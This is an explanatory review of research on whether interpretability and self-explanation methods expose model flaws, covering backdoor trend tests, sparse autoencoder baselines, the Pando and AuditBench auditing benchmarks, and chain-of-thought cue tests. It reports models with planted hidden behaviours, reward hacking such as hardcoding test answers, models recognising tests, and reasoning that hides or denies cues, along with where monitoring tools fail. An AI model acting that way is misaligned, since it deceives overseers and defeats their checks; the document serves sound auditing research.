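Randomizing a network's weights erases everything it has learned, and real models usually differ from each other by less than that. An explanation method's output might change under randomization but stay the same after a smaller change to the network.

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, introduced *trend-based* tests, which change the model or the input gradually. In one test, they train a backdoor into a normal network, so that it learns to give a particular label whenever a small trigger pattern, whose location is known exactly, appears in the image. They save copies of the network during training and record two numbers for each copy: the probability it gives to the backdoor's label on an image with the trigger, and the share of the trigger that falls within the top 10% of features in the explanation. The explanation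 method's score is the correlation between the two series. In their worked example, the plain gradient scored 0.979 and LIME 0.607.

He and colleagues designed these tests because the usual deletion tests can favour random explanations. For a model that detects security flaws in computer code, deleting the 20% of the code that the gradient marked as most important lowered the prediction score by 72.33%. Deleting the top 20% according to Integrated Gradients lowered it by 72.39%, and deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88.13%. Code with pieces missing looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score can fall sharply whether or not the missing pieces mattered. The backdoor test avoids this problem because it doesn't require deleting any of the input.

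How well a method appears to perform depends on the test. Every method He and colleagues examined seemed unable to handle complex data when tested by deletion, but Integrated Gradients did well on the trend tests. They also found that a method's settings strongly affect its faithfulness, and they criticise researchers who choose settings because the resulting features make more sense to people.

However, the correlation doesn't measure how much of the trigger a method finds. If coverage of the trigger rose only from 1% to 2% but tracked the backdoor's strength perfectly, the method would score 1 despite missing nearly all of the trigger. Anyone using the test should therefore report the coverage alongside the correlation. The test also assumes that the network relies on the trigger's features, so He and colleagues recommend backdoors that other researchers have reconstructed from the network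 itself.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need a different check, because they are themselves trained networks. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activations x as a sum of feature directions d_j, each with a strength z_j that is usually zero:

x ≈ Σ z_j · d_j

The encoder computes the strengths, and the decoder stores the directions. Training is supposed to find directions that correspond to concepts the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the language model unchanged and making part of the autoencoder random. If the usual quality measures detect meaningful features, these partly random autoencoders should score much worse.

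They used three such measures besides the accuracy of the reconstruction:

- **Interpretability.** A language model describes a feature after seeing the texts that activate it most. A separate instance then uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the feature.
- **Probing.** A simple classifier tries to recognise a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a single feature. Guessing would score 0.50.
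- **Causal editing.** The researchers swap feature values to change one fact and leave others alone, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French.

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results by comparing baselines with fully trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. This summary slightly overstates the baselines' performance because the probing and editing scores come from different baselines. The table covers one autoencoder design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model.

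| Version | What stays random | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions can move only a little from random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Directions never move | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | The patterns that activate each feature | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

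No single baseline matches the fully trained autoencoders on every measure. Across all designs and layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The baselines still score far too well for high scores on these measures to be strong evidence. On probing, the frozen decoder keeps 87% of the trained version's advantage over guessing. The soft-frozen version edits facts as well as the trained version does, even though its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that even one of the 73,728 features could get that close to any particular concept's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They suspect that with so many features, some will line up with a concept by luck, and that the trained encoder is good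 at picking useful combinations of random directions.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to count how many an autoencoder found. With some features common and others rare, as in real models, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mostly the most common features. Autoencoders could therefore miss hidden flaws, since a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances may well depend on rare features. TopK's advantage may come from the artificial setting, because on real activations random baselines did about as well against TopK as against the other designs.

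Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves. That seems right. High scores don't show that the model uses a feature, but that doesn't mean trained autoencoders find nothing.

These experiments also don't show that the features are insensitive to the model. Only parts of the autoencoder are random. The activations still come from a trained language model, so the output can depend heavily on that model, as it did in Guo and colleagues' test with toxic comments.

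A closer counterpart to the test on heatmaps would be to randomise the language model. Heap and colleagues, cited by Korznikov and colleagues, did this and found that autoencoders produce features even for language models with random weights. Finding features is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model has learned anything. A researcher would have to show that the features of a trained model differ from those of a random one.

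### Robustness is a different property

Robustness, meaning similar explanations for similar inputs, does not show that an explanation depends on the model, though researchers often treat it as a mark of a trustworthy explanation. A method that highlights the top left corner of every photograph for every model is perfectly robust but useless. Its explanation never changes, so I(T;E) = 0 in the terms used earlier.

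*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) avoids this problem by requiring similar explanations for similar models or cases and distinct explanations for distinct ones. Noise fails the first requirement because its explanations are never similar, and the constant highlight fails the second because it never changes. Schuster and Boge interpret the randomisation results of Adebayo and colleagues as a failure to give distinct explanations for distinct models.

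The robustness of an explanation method can even hide a flaw in the model. An adversarial example is an input with a change too small for people to notice that still flips the model's answer. A method that returned the same heatmap before and after the change would look stable, but it would hide the model's fragility.

The two properties are easy to confuse because papers name them differently. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the "sensitivity" of an autoencoder feature as the probability that it stays active when someone paraphrases the text, which is robustness in the terms used here. A feature that was active on every text would score a perfect 1 on this measure.

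Huang and colleagues' results are still useful for rare features, which can't score well just by being active most of the time. They define a rare feature as one active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, so one that fired at random would stay active after a paraphrase at most 5% of the time. Rare features stayed active 64.5% of the time when the autoencoder could use up to 32 features at once, but only 49.7% when the limit rose to 128, even though reconstruction improved. An auditor who chose the autoencoder with the best reconstruction could therefore get rare features whose activity depends on the wording, although Huang and colleagues note that some rare features may represent wording and should change with it.

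Schuster and Boge acknowledge that an explanation could meet both of their requirements and still be incorrect. It could also be irrelevant. For example, a list of the average weight in each layer would be similar for similar models and usually different for different ones, but it would never reveal that a classifier relies on snow.

### What some attributions can't reveal

An explanation that depends on the model doesn't guarantee that a user can work out how the model behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a large class of methods, including Integrated Gradients, whose signed scores pass the randomisation test, and SHAP, which divides credit among features using a formula from game theory.

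These methods have two properties that sound desirable. They are *complete*, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for some baseline, such as a blank image or the average over a dataset. They are also *linear*, meaning if a model is the sum of simpler models, its scores are the sums of theirs.

A model with one feature can show the problem. Suppose a bank rates loan applicants only on their savings s, the baseline is s = 0, and an applicant has s = 1. Under model A, the applicant's result equals s. Under model B, it rises by 1.5 per unit of savings until s = 0.8, where it reaches 1.2, and then falls by 1 per unit. Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 for this applicant, so completeness forces the only feature, savings, to have an attribution score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both. But saving a little more would raise the applicant's result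 under model A and lower it under model B.

Anyone who sees only the score has to answer the question "Would more savings help?" the same way for both models. If she says yes with probability p, she is right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, just as they would if she ignored the explanation and tossed a coin. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, since a model can be a sum of parts like these.

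The theorems cover several questions people want explanations to answer, including how a model would respond to a change in a feature, whether it relies on a spurious feature, and what a rejected applicant should do differently. For each question, no rule for drawing conclusions from complete and linear attributions can *guarantee* a better result than guessing, provided the class of possible models is rich enough to include pairs like A and B. Neural networks easily meet that condition.

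The theorems concern the worst models in the class, and they don't show how often real networks behave like model B. They also assume that the user has only the attribution to go on, while a real loan officer might know that extra savings rarely count against anyone. And they don't cover methods that lack completeness, such as the plain gradient. It gives 1 for model A and −1 for model B, which is correct for small changes but can mislead about larger ones.

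A much simpler approach is to test the model directly. Running both models at s = 1.1 gives 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B, which answers the question for a change of that size. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on suitable inputs, and they show that this can outperform more complicated attribution methods. But it requires knowing what to test. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can edit the snow out of a photograph and run the classifier again. Without that suspicion, she first needs an explanation that draws her attention to the snow.

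## Checking that an explanation exposes the flaw that matters

The husky experiment was an easy test of LIME in one respect, because snow is obvious in a photograph and many of the students suspected the model was using it without seeing an explanation. Someone checking a new model usually doesn't know what might be wrong with it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations under these harder conditions in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis in knee X-rays and tell dog breeds apart. To make some of the networks flawed, they added a cue to the training images of one class: a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

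To confirm that a network relied on its cue, they added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often its answer switched to the cue's class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. This check doesn't use explanations, so using it to test them isn't circular.

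### Cues that nobody has pointed out

Adebayo and colleagues examined heatmaps from four feature attribution methods. They also examined TCAV, which measures how much a network's answer depends on a concept the user specifies, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on an answer.

The table covers images that contain the hospital tag. It gives the similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical) between each method's heatmap and an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag.

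| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it, so testing only the flawed networks would have made all four methods look successful. On dog photographs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more for the sound networks than for the flawed ones. Guided Backpropagation has the highest scores in every column, as expected of a method that traces edges whatever the network has learned. SSIM penalises noise, so comparisons between methods may be unfair, but each method's scores for flawed and sound networks should still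 be comparable.

None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it also had trouble detecting the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, TCAV's results for flawed and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable. With the influence method, more of the top-ranked training images contained the cue if the network relied on it, but a user could notice this only by starting from an image with the cue.

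Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps from flawed and sound networks on ordinary images without any cue, which is what an unsuspecting user would probably look at. They conclude that the heatmaps give no warning of the tag. The results for Guided Backpropagation support this, since the two networks' heatmaps for hand X-rays had a similarity of 0.75. For the other methods the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale, so those heatmaps did differ. That difference might still not warn anyone, because heatmaps from two sound networks might differ as much, and a difference is of little use unless it points to something suspicious.

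The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about possible spurious cues and told the other nothing. These are the median answers:

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, warning |
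|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues reasonably conclude that no explanation led unwarned people to reject the flawed network, and that only TCAV led warned people to do so. But rejection is a demanding standard. Unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed network a point below the sound one, while people without explanations rated them the same, so these explanations seem to have helped a little.

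The influential training images didn't help the unwarned group tell the flawed network from the sound one. They lowered the group's rating of the flawed network from 4 to 3, but lowered its rating of the sound network just as much. In a study with no sound network, the first drop would have looked like a success. The husky experiment couldn't rule out this kind of general drop in trust.

A study of an explanation method should therefore report both its hit rate h, the share of flawed models that people flag when they use it, and its false-alarm rate f, the share of sound models that they flag. If a share p of all models are flawed, the probability that a flagged model is flawed is

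h·p / (h·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose one model in ten is flawed and two explanation methods each have a hit rate of 80%. The first has a false-alarm rate of 60%, so only 13% of the models it flags are flawed, barely above the 10% of all models that are. The second has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so 64% of the models it flags are flawed. The hit rate alone does not distinguish the two methods.

### Hidden rules and a limit on examples

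Similarity to an ideal heatmap only indirectly measures whether an explanation is useful. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) instead measured whether explanations help someone predict what a model will do.

The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions. Each copy decides whether to buy a car, choose a film, or violate a safety policy under varying oversight. Every input lists ten fields, such as colour or release year, and each model follows its own randomly generated decision tree, which uses only one to four of the ten. For instance, a model in the policy scenario might answer "yes" only if logging is off and the risk is above 70. The researchers kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation examples.

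An AI agent then tries to work out the rule from the model's decisions on ten random inputs and, in most conditions, the output of one interpretability tool on the same ten. GPT-5.1 writes its best guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 applies that guess to 90 new inputs. The agent's score is the share of the model's decisions that it predicts correctly.

The limit of ten examples guards against a common mistake. Suppose an auditor can question a model freely, and a tool vaguely links the model's activations to oversight. The auditor asks the model about oversight, the answer reveals the model's rule, and the researchers credit the tool. But an auditor without the tool might have got the same answer with a few sensible questions. Zhong and colleagues call this the *elicitation confounder*.

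They also trained a third of the models to explain their decisions correctly, a third to explain them with a false rule, and a third to give only the decision. When models explained their decisions correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool.

A theorem in the paper limits how much a tool can add. Let D be the examples, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. For a predictor that makes the best possible use of whatever it has, adding W raises accuracy by at most

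√( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where I is the mutual information in natural units. If W contains no information about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide, the gain is zero. This resembles the earlier result about what a person already knows. Real agents don't make the best possible use of their evidence, though, so a tool could also help them by presenting old information more conveniently.

The next table shows the results for models that give no explanation. The right-hand column gives the F1 score for naming the fields the rule uses.

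| What the agent had besides ten examples | Decisions predicted (%) | Fields identified (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 73.6 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 60.2 |

Relevance patching refines the gradient by using different rules for passing credit back through the network's layers. Circuit tracing follows how features in earlier layers contribute to later ones.

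The gains in accuracy are small. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so the interval for gradients overlaps with the one for no tool, and the interval for relevance patching only just avoids overlapping with it. Every agent saw the same examples from the same models, so a paired comparison would be more precise than comparing these intervals. A simple program that didn't look inside the models scored 77.1% by taking a majority vote among the decision trees that fitted the ten examples. Knowing the form of the rule was therefore nearly as useful as seeing the gradients.

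The gains in identifying fields are much larger than the gains in prediction accuracy, at 16.8 points for relevance patching. An agent can know which fields matter and still predict badly, because it also has to find the thresholds and the order of the tests. A tree with four fields has 2⁴ − 1 = 15 decision points, too many to determine from ten examples. For these trees, relevance patching improved the identification of fields by 22.7 points but the accuracy of predictions by only 3.6. With three examples instead of ten, the lead in accuracy averaged about ten points across trees of all sizes, so tools seem to help most when other evidence is scarce.

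### What the scores varied with

To find out why some tools helped and others didn't, Zhong and colleagues reduced each tool's output to one number per field. For gradients, they added up the gradient's size over the field's words. For the logit lens, they measured how strongly the activations pointed to the field's name. For sparse autoencoders, they added up the activity of features whose descriptions mention the field. They did this for 80 of the car-buying models and the five fields with two possible values.

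They then calculated how much of the variation in these numbers was explained by the field's identity, its value, and whether the model's rule used it. The table gives the share of variance (R²) explained by the field's identity, then the share each further fact adds.

| Source of the score | Which field it is | + its value | + whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
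| Gradients | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Autoencoder features, common ones weighted less | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Autoencoder features, chosen by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The last column matters most because only the rule differs between models. If a score depends entirely on which field is being scored, colour will get the same score in a model that buys cars by colour and in a model that ignores colour. The logit lens comes fairly close to this, since nearly half the variation in its scores depends on the field's identity and only 2% on whether the rule uses the field. Autoencoder features chosen by gradient have a different problem, since none of the three facts explains more than a tiny part of the variation in their scores.

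In a separate analysis of all ten fields, Zhong and colleagues calculated how often a field that the rule uses scores higher than one it ignores. This happens more than 79% of the time for gradients and relevance patching, but about 50% of the time for autoencoders, which is no better than chance.

This is the most direct evidence so far about what makes a method sensitive to differences between models. Because the researchers assigned the rules at random, the fields a model uses are no more likely than the ones it ignores to have prominent names or unusual values. If a method consistently gives the used fields higher scores, those scores must depend on what the model has learned.

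The analysis depends on how the researchers turned each output into a number. The autoencoder scores rely on written feature descriptions, which may be poor. The researchers also used ready-made autoencoders for Gemma, so these may lack features for rules that were later trained into the model.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a two-billion-parameter model with synthetic rules may not capture the complexity of real behaviour, but argue that the failures are still informative because tools that do poorly in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one. That seems plausible but not certain. In Pando, the target is always a labelled part of the input, which suits methods that score parts of the input. A hidden objective may not correspond to any particular words in the prompt, and a method that names concepts could have the advantage in that case.

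Better presentation also seems unlikely to fix the weaker tools. The researchers had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on the existing methods. The agent tested 78 variants, including some based on autoencoder features and attention weights. It raised accuracy by one or two points over relevance patching but found no new source of information.

### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

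*AuditBench* covers flaws that no list of input fields would capture. Its 56 models have 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 talks to a model, with or without an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers compared 13 tool configurations, running the agent 16 times on each model with each configuration.

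The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which doesn't look inside the model. That tool uses a second language model to write many varied prompts and gives the agent the responses. Tools that read or alter activations did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models trained more robustly against disclosure, they lowered it by three or four points. Activation oracles were among the better of these tools, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

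Some successes don't show in the averages. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up, and the agent identified this in only 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle.

In other cases a tool produced relevant evidence and the agent failed anyway. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it. One is that agents often neglect their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered one text-generation tool, the agent never used it. Another is that tools can distract agents. Those that read summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing system, questioned the model roughly one third as often as agents without the summaries, and many pursued ideas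 from Petri instead of exploring for themselves.

The remaining reason is that agents struggle to get from evidence to the right hypothesis. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

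In the notation used earlier, the explanation had information about the flaw, so I(T;E) was above zero, but little of it reached the agent's conclusion. A study that measures only final success can't tell this apart from a tool with nothing to offer. Researchers should therefore test a tool's output directly as well, for instance by having a judge who knows the flaw check whether the output contains evidence of it. (The AuditBench researchers did something like this while developing their tools.)

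Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour. The agent knows there is something to find and has ten guesses, so the success rates show how often it finds a planted behaviour but not how often it would report one in a model without any. One result suggests that such false alarms matter. A tool that steers a model's activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

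### Turning activations into text

Agents struggle to interpret lists of features, so a tool that describes activations in ordinary language may help. Tools for reading activations are also becoming more urgent. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to fully understand neural networks to safety work with nearer benefits. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor only what a model writes may therefore miss more of its problems.

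Activation oracles depend on the user to ask the right questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that works without questions. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a written description z, and a reconstructor turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so the description has to preserve whatever is needed to rebuild the activation. The trained versions recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

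This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, and they contain false statements at a substantial rate that did not fall with training. For instance, one description claimed that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle, which it didn't. Broad themes are more reliable than specific details, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the input text this way, and it is unclear whether the same patterns hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

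They used a different test for one such claim, that a model has recognised it is being tested. Nobody can observe this directly, so they changed conditions that should affect it and checked whether the descriptions changed too. In 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model's own output never mentioned it. The rate was 4% for transcripts of ordinary coding work, and came from two transcripts about designing evaluations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate.

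Test prompts and ordinary prompts also differ in wording, so the verbaliser might simply be responding to that difference. Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence because it kept the prompts the same. They pushed the activations towards or away from a representation of being tested, and the descriptions changed in the expected direction.

They also had an AI agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits known errors in the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. Its quirks include adding chocolate to recipes. With the new tool, agents could find the common cause of these quirks even without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably improve their success in any configuration, because it revealed individual quirks but not what linked them.

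This result is promising, but it is subject to an unusual form of the elicitation confounder. The verbaliser started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contain knowledge of the flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the training as drawing out the model's latent knowledge. A useful control would be to feed the same verbaliser with activations from a model without the flaw. If it still wrote about exploiting the reward model, its descriptions would be a poor guide to which model has the flaw.

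Activation oracles have similar weaknesses. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) name hallucination and vagueness as the main ones. They changed the training in four ways, which made the oracles considerably more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. They also note that oracles are hard to evaluate, partly because an oracle can answer a question by reconstructing the text near the activation, without reading anything about the model's state. More training doesn't always help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

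Confidence scores help an auditor a little in deciding which of an oracle's answers to check first, but many confident answers will still be wrong. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle's correct answers had higher confidence than its wrong ones more than 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A person using a model often needs to know whether to accept a particular answer. Explanations of the model's reasons may not help much with this, because a sound model can make a reasonable mistake, as with the misidentified guitar.

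A more promising kind of explanation compares the new case with cases the model has learned from. In *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021) developed one for models that predict a number, such as a shop's sales. Their method finds the most similar training cases, leaving out those on which the model did badly, and calculates

R = −(β·d₁ + (1 − β)·d₂)

where d₁ is the average distance to these neighbours, d₂ is the gap between the model's prediction and the neighbours' average true value, and β is usually 0.5. A low score means that the case is unlike the training data or that the prediction is out of line with similar cases. A chart displays the new case beside its neighbours. In one example, the shop was much larger than its neighbours and spent more on advertising, so a manager could guess that the model's sales forecast was too low.

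Lower scores tended to go with larger errors, with an average correlation of −0.56 across 117 combinations of dataset and model. The correlation was close to zero in some combinations and close to −1 in others. The score is useful although it uses only the training data and the model's predictions and doesn't describe how the model works. When a model reports its own confidence, it is harder to establish whether an explanation predicts errors any better than that confidence does.

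### Which properties make a method sensitive

*Tracking causal use* has the best support among the properties that might make explanations differ between trustworthy and untrustworthy models. A method has this property if its scores follow what the model uses to reach its answer. In Pando, the method whose scores followed the rules most closely was also the most helpful, plain gradients came next, and methods whose scores barely followed the rules brought no reliable benefit. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, provide some preliminary support from larger models. They made the Jacobian lens, which is also based on gradients, better at revealing the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning, partly by discarding noisy gradients.

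The evidence is only moderate. The methods in Pando differ in many ways besides this one, and the variance decomposition covers one scenario. Using gradients also doesn't guarantee the property. In the heatmaps of Adebayo and colleagues, plain gradients highlighted tags that the network ignored. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to a pixel, and a network may respond slightly to such changes even if adding or removing the whole tag wouldn't change its answer.

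*Comparison with a reference model* means checking how a model's explanation or activations differ from those of a similar model without the flaw. Good evidence suggests that this strengthens the signal of the flaw. The logit lens barely picked up the quirks in Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models without a comparison to the original model. *AuditBench* cites work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared activations from before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the training data much better than agents that could only prompt the model.

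The evidence that comparison reveals the flaw itself is weaker, because the difference between two models also includes traces of the training that introduced the flaw. Comparison can also remove only what the two models share. If it removed all the variation in Pando's logit lens scores that comes from a field's identity and value, whether the rule uses the field would account for about 4% (0.023 / 0.530) of the remaining variation, compared with 59% for relevance patching. A suitable reference model may also not exist, because an earlier version of a model can have the same flaw.

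*Independence from input content* means that an explanation doesn't just repeat what is in the input. Several results suggest that lacking it is harmful. Guided Backpropagation traces edges and scored highest for highlighting tags that the network ignored, the logit lens mostly reflected which field it was applied to, and oracles can reconstruct nearby text. But independence is not enough. Autoencoder features chosen by gradient depended less on the field and its value than any other score in Pando, yet they were useless for telling which fields a rule used.

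It may also matter that a method *doesn't require the user to name the flaw*. TCAV worked only when someone had thought to test for the right concept, while natural language autoencoders suggested the cause of a model's quirks without the user asking a question. The evidence for this property is weak because it comes mainly from one flawed model, and the sparse autoencoder in the same audit didn't need the user to ask a question either.

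## Checking the explanations language models give of themselves

When a language model explains its own answer, the model being checked supplies the evidence, and its training rewards text that people like. *From Plausible to Actionable* attributes the persuasiveness of self-explanations partly to developers optimising models to be coherent and helpful, and to models' tendency to agree with their users. LIME's heatmaps can also be wrong, but LIME is not trained to produce heatmaps that people like. The paper also argues that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, and generates its explanation by that same process.

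Most of the earlier tests don't work well on language models' self-explanations. A language model with random weights writes gibberish, so self-explanations pass the randomisation test trivially. Deleting the words an explanation cites is also an unreliable test. A model may still call a review positive after every sentiment word is deleted, and it may change its answer because a comma was deleted. Gradient-based checks are nearly impossible on very large or proprietary models, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), so researchers mostly compare inputs with outputs.

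It also matters which text people check. *Visible reasoning*, or chain of thought, is what a model writes before it answers. It can affect the answer, because the model uses that text as input when it generates the answer. Some products show users only a *summary* of this reasoning, which may leave out parts of it. A *justification* comes after the answer, so it can't have influenced it. The tests below cover visible reasoning and justifications, but not summaries.

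### The cue test

The standard test plants a cause and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed that features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert could sway a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a version with four steps:

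1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the one the cue points to.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

The score is the share of the cases kept in step 3 in which the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

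In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training taught models to exploit such cues for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models deny seeing a hint that demonstrably changed their answer.

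Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and got much higher scores, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result. Young's cues were more explicit, the two studies used different criteria for acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between them.

The scoring criteria alone can make a very large difference. Young scored the same cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning *depended* on the cue. The second accepted any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models.

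| Cue | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge (%) | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Hidden data contain an answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Models acknowledge the professor cue most often when acknowledgements are counted by phrase matching, but it is among the cues they acknowledge least under the stricter procedure. A score from a cue test therefore means little without knowing what counted as an acknowledgement.

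Keywords related to the cue appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the cue in their answers, but the prompt asked them to select one answer, so they may have left it out because their replies were short. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will often miss mentions of the cue in the reasoning.

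### Cues that arrive through tools

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro. The cues reveal a preference instead of an answer. In one scenario, the model discusses a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and its input shows which political side the user is on. The cue is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appears either in the user's message or as a software tool's output.

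To count here, the reasoning had to state the decision to tailor the answer, not just mention the cue. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool, even with identical wording. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

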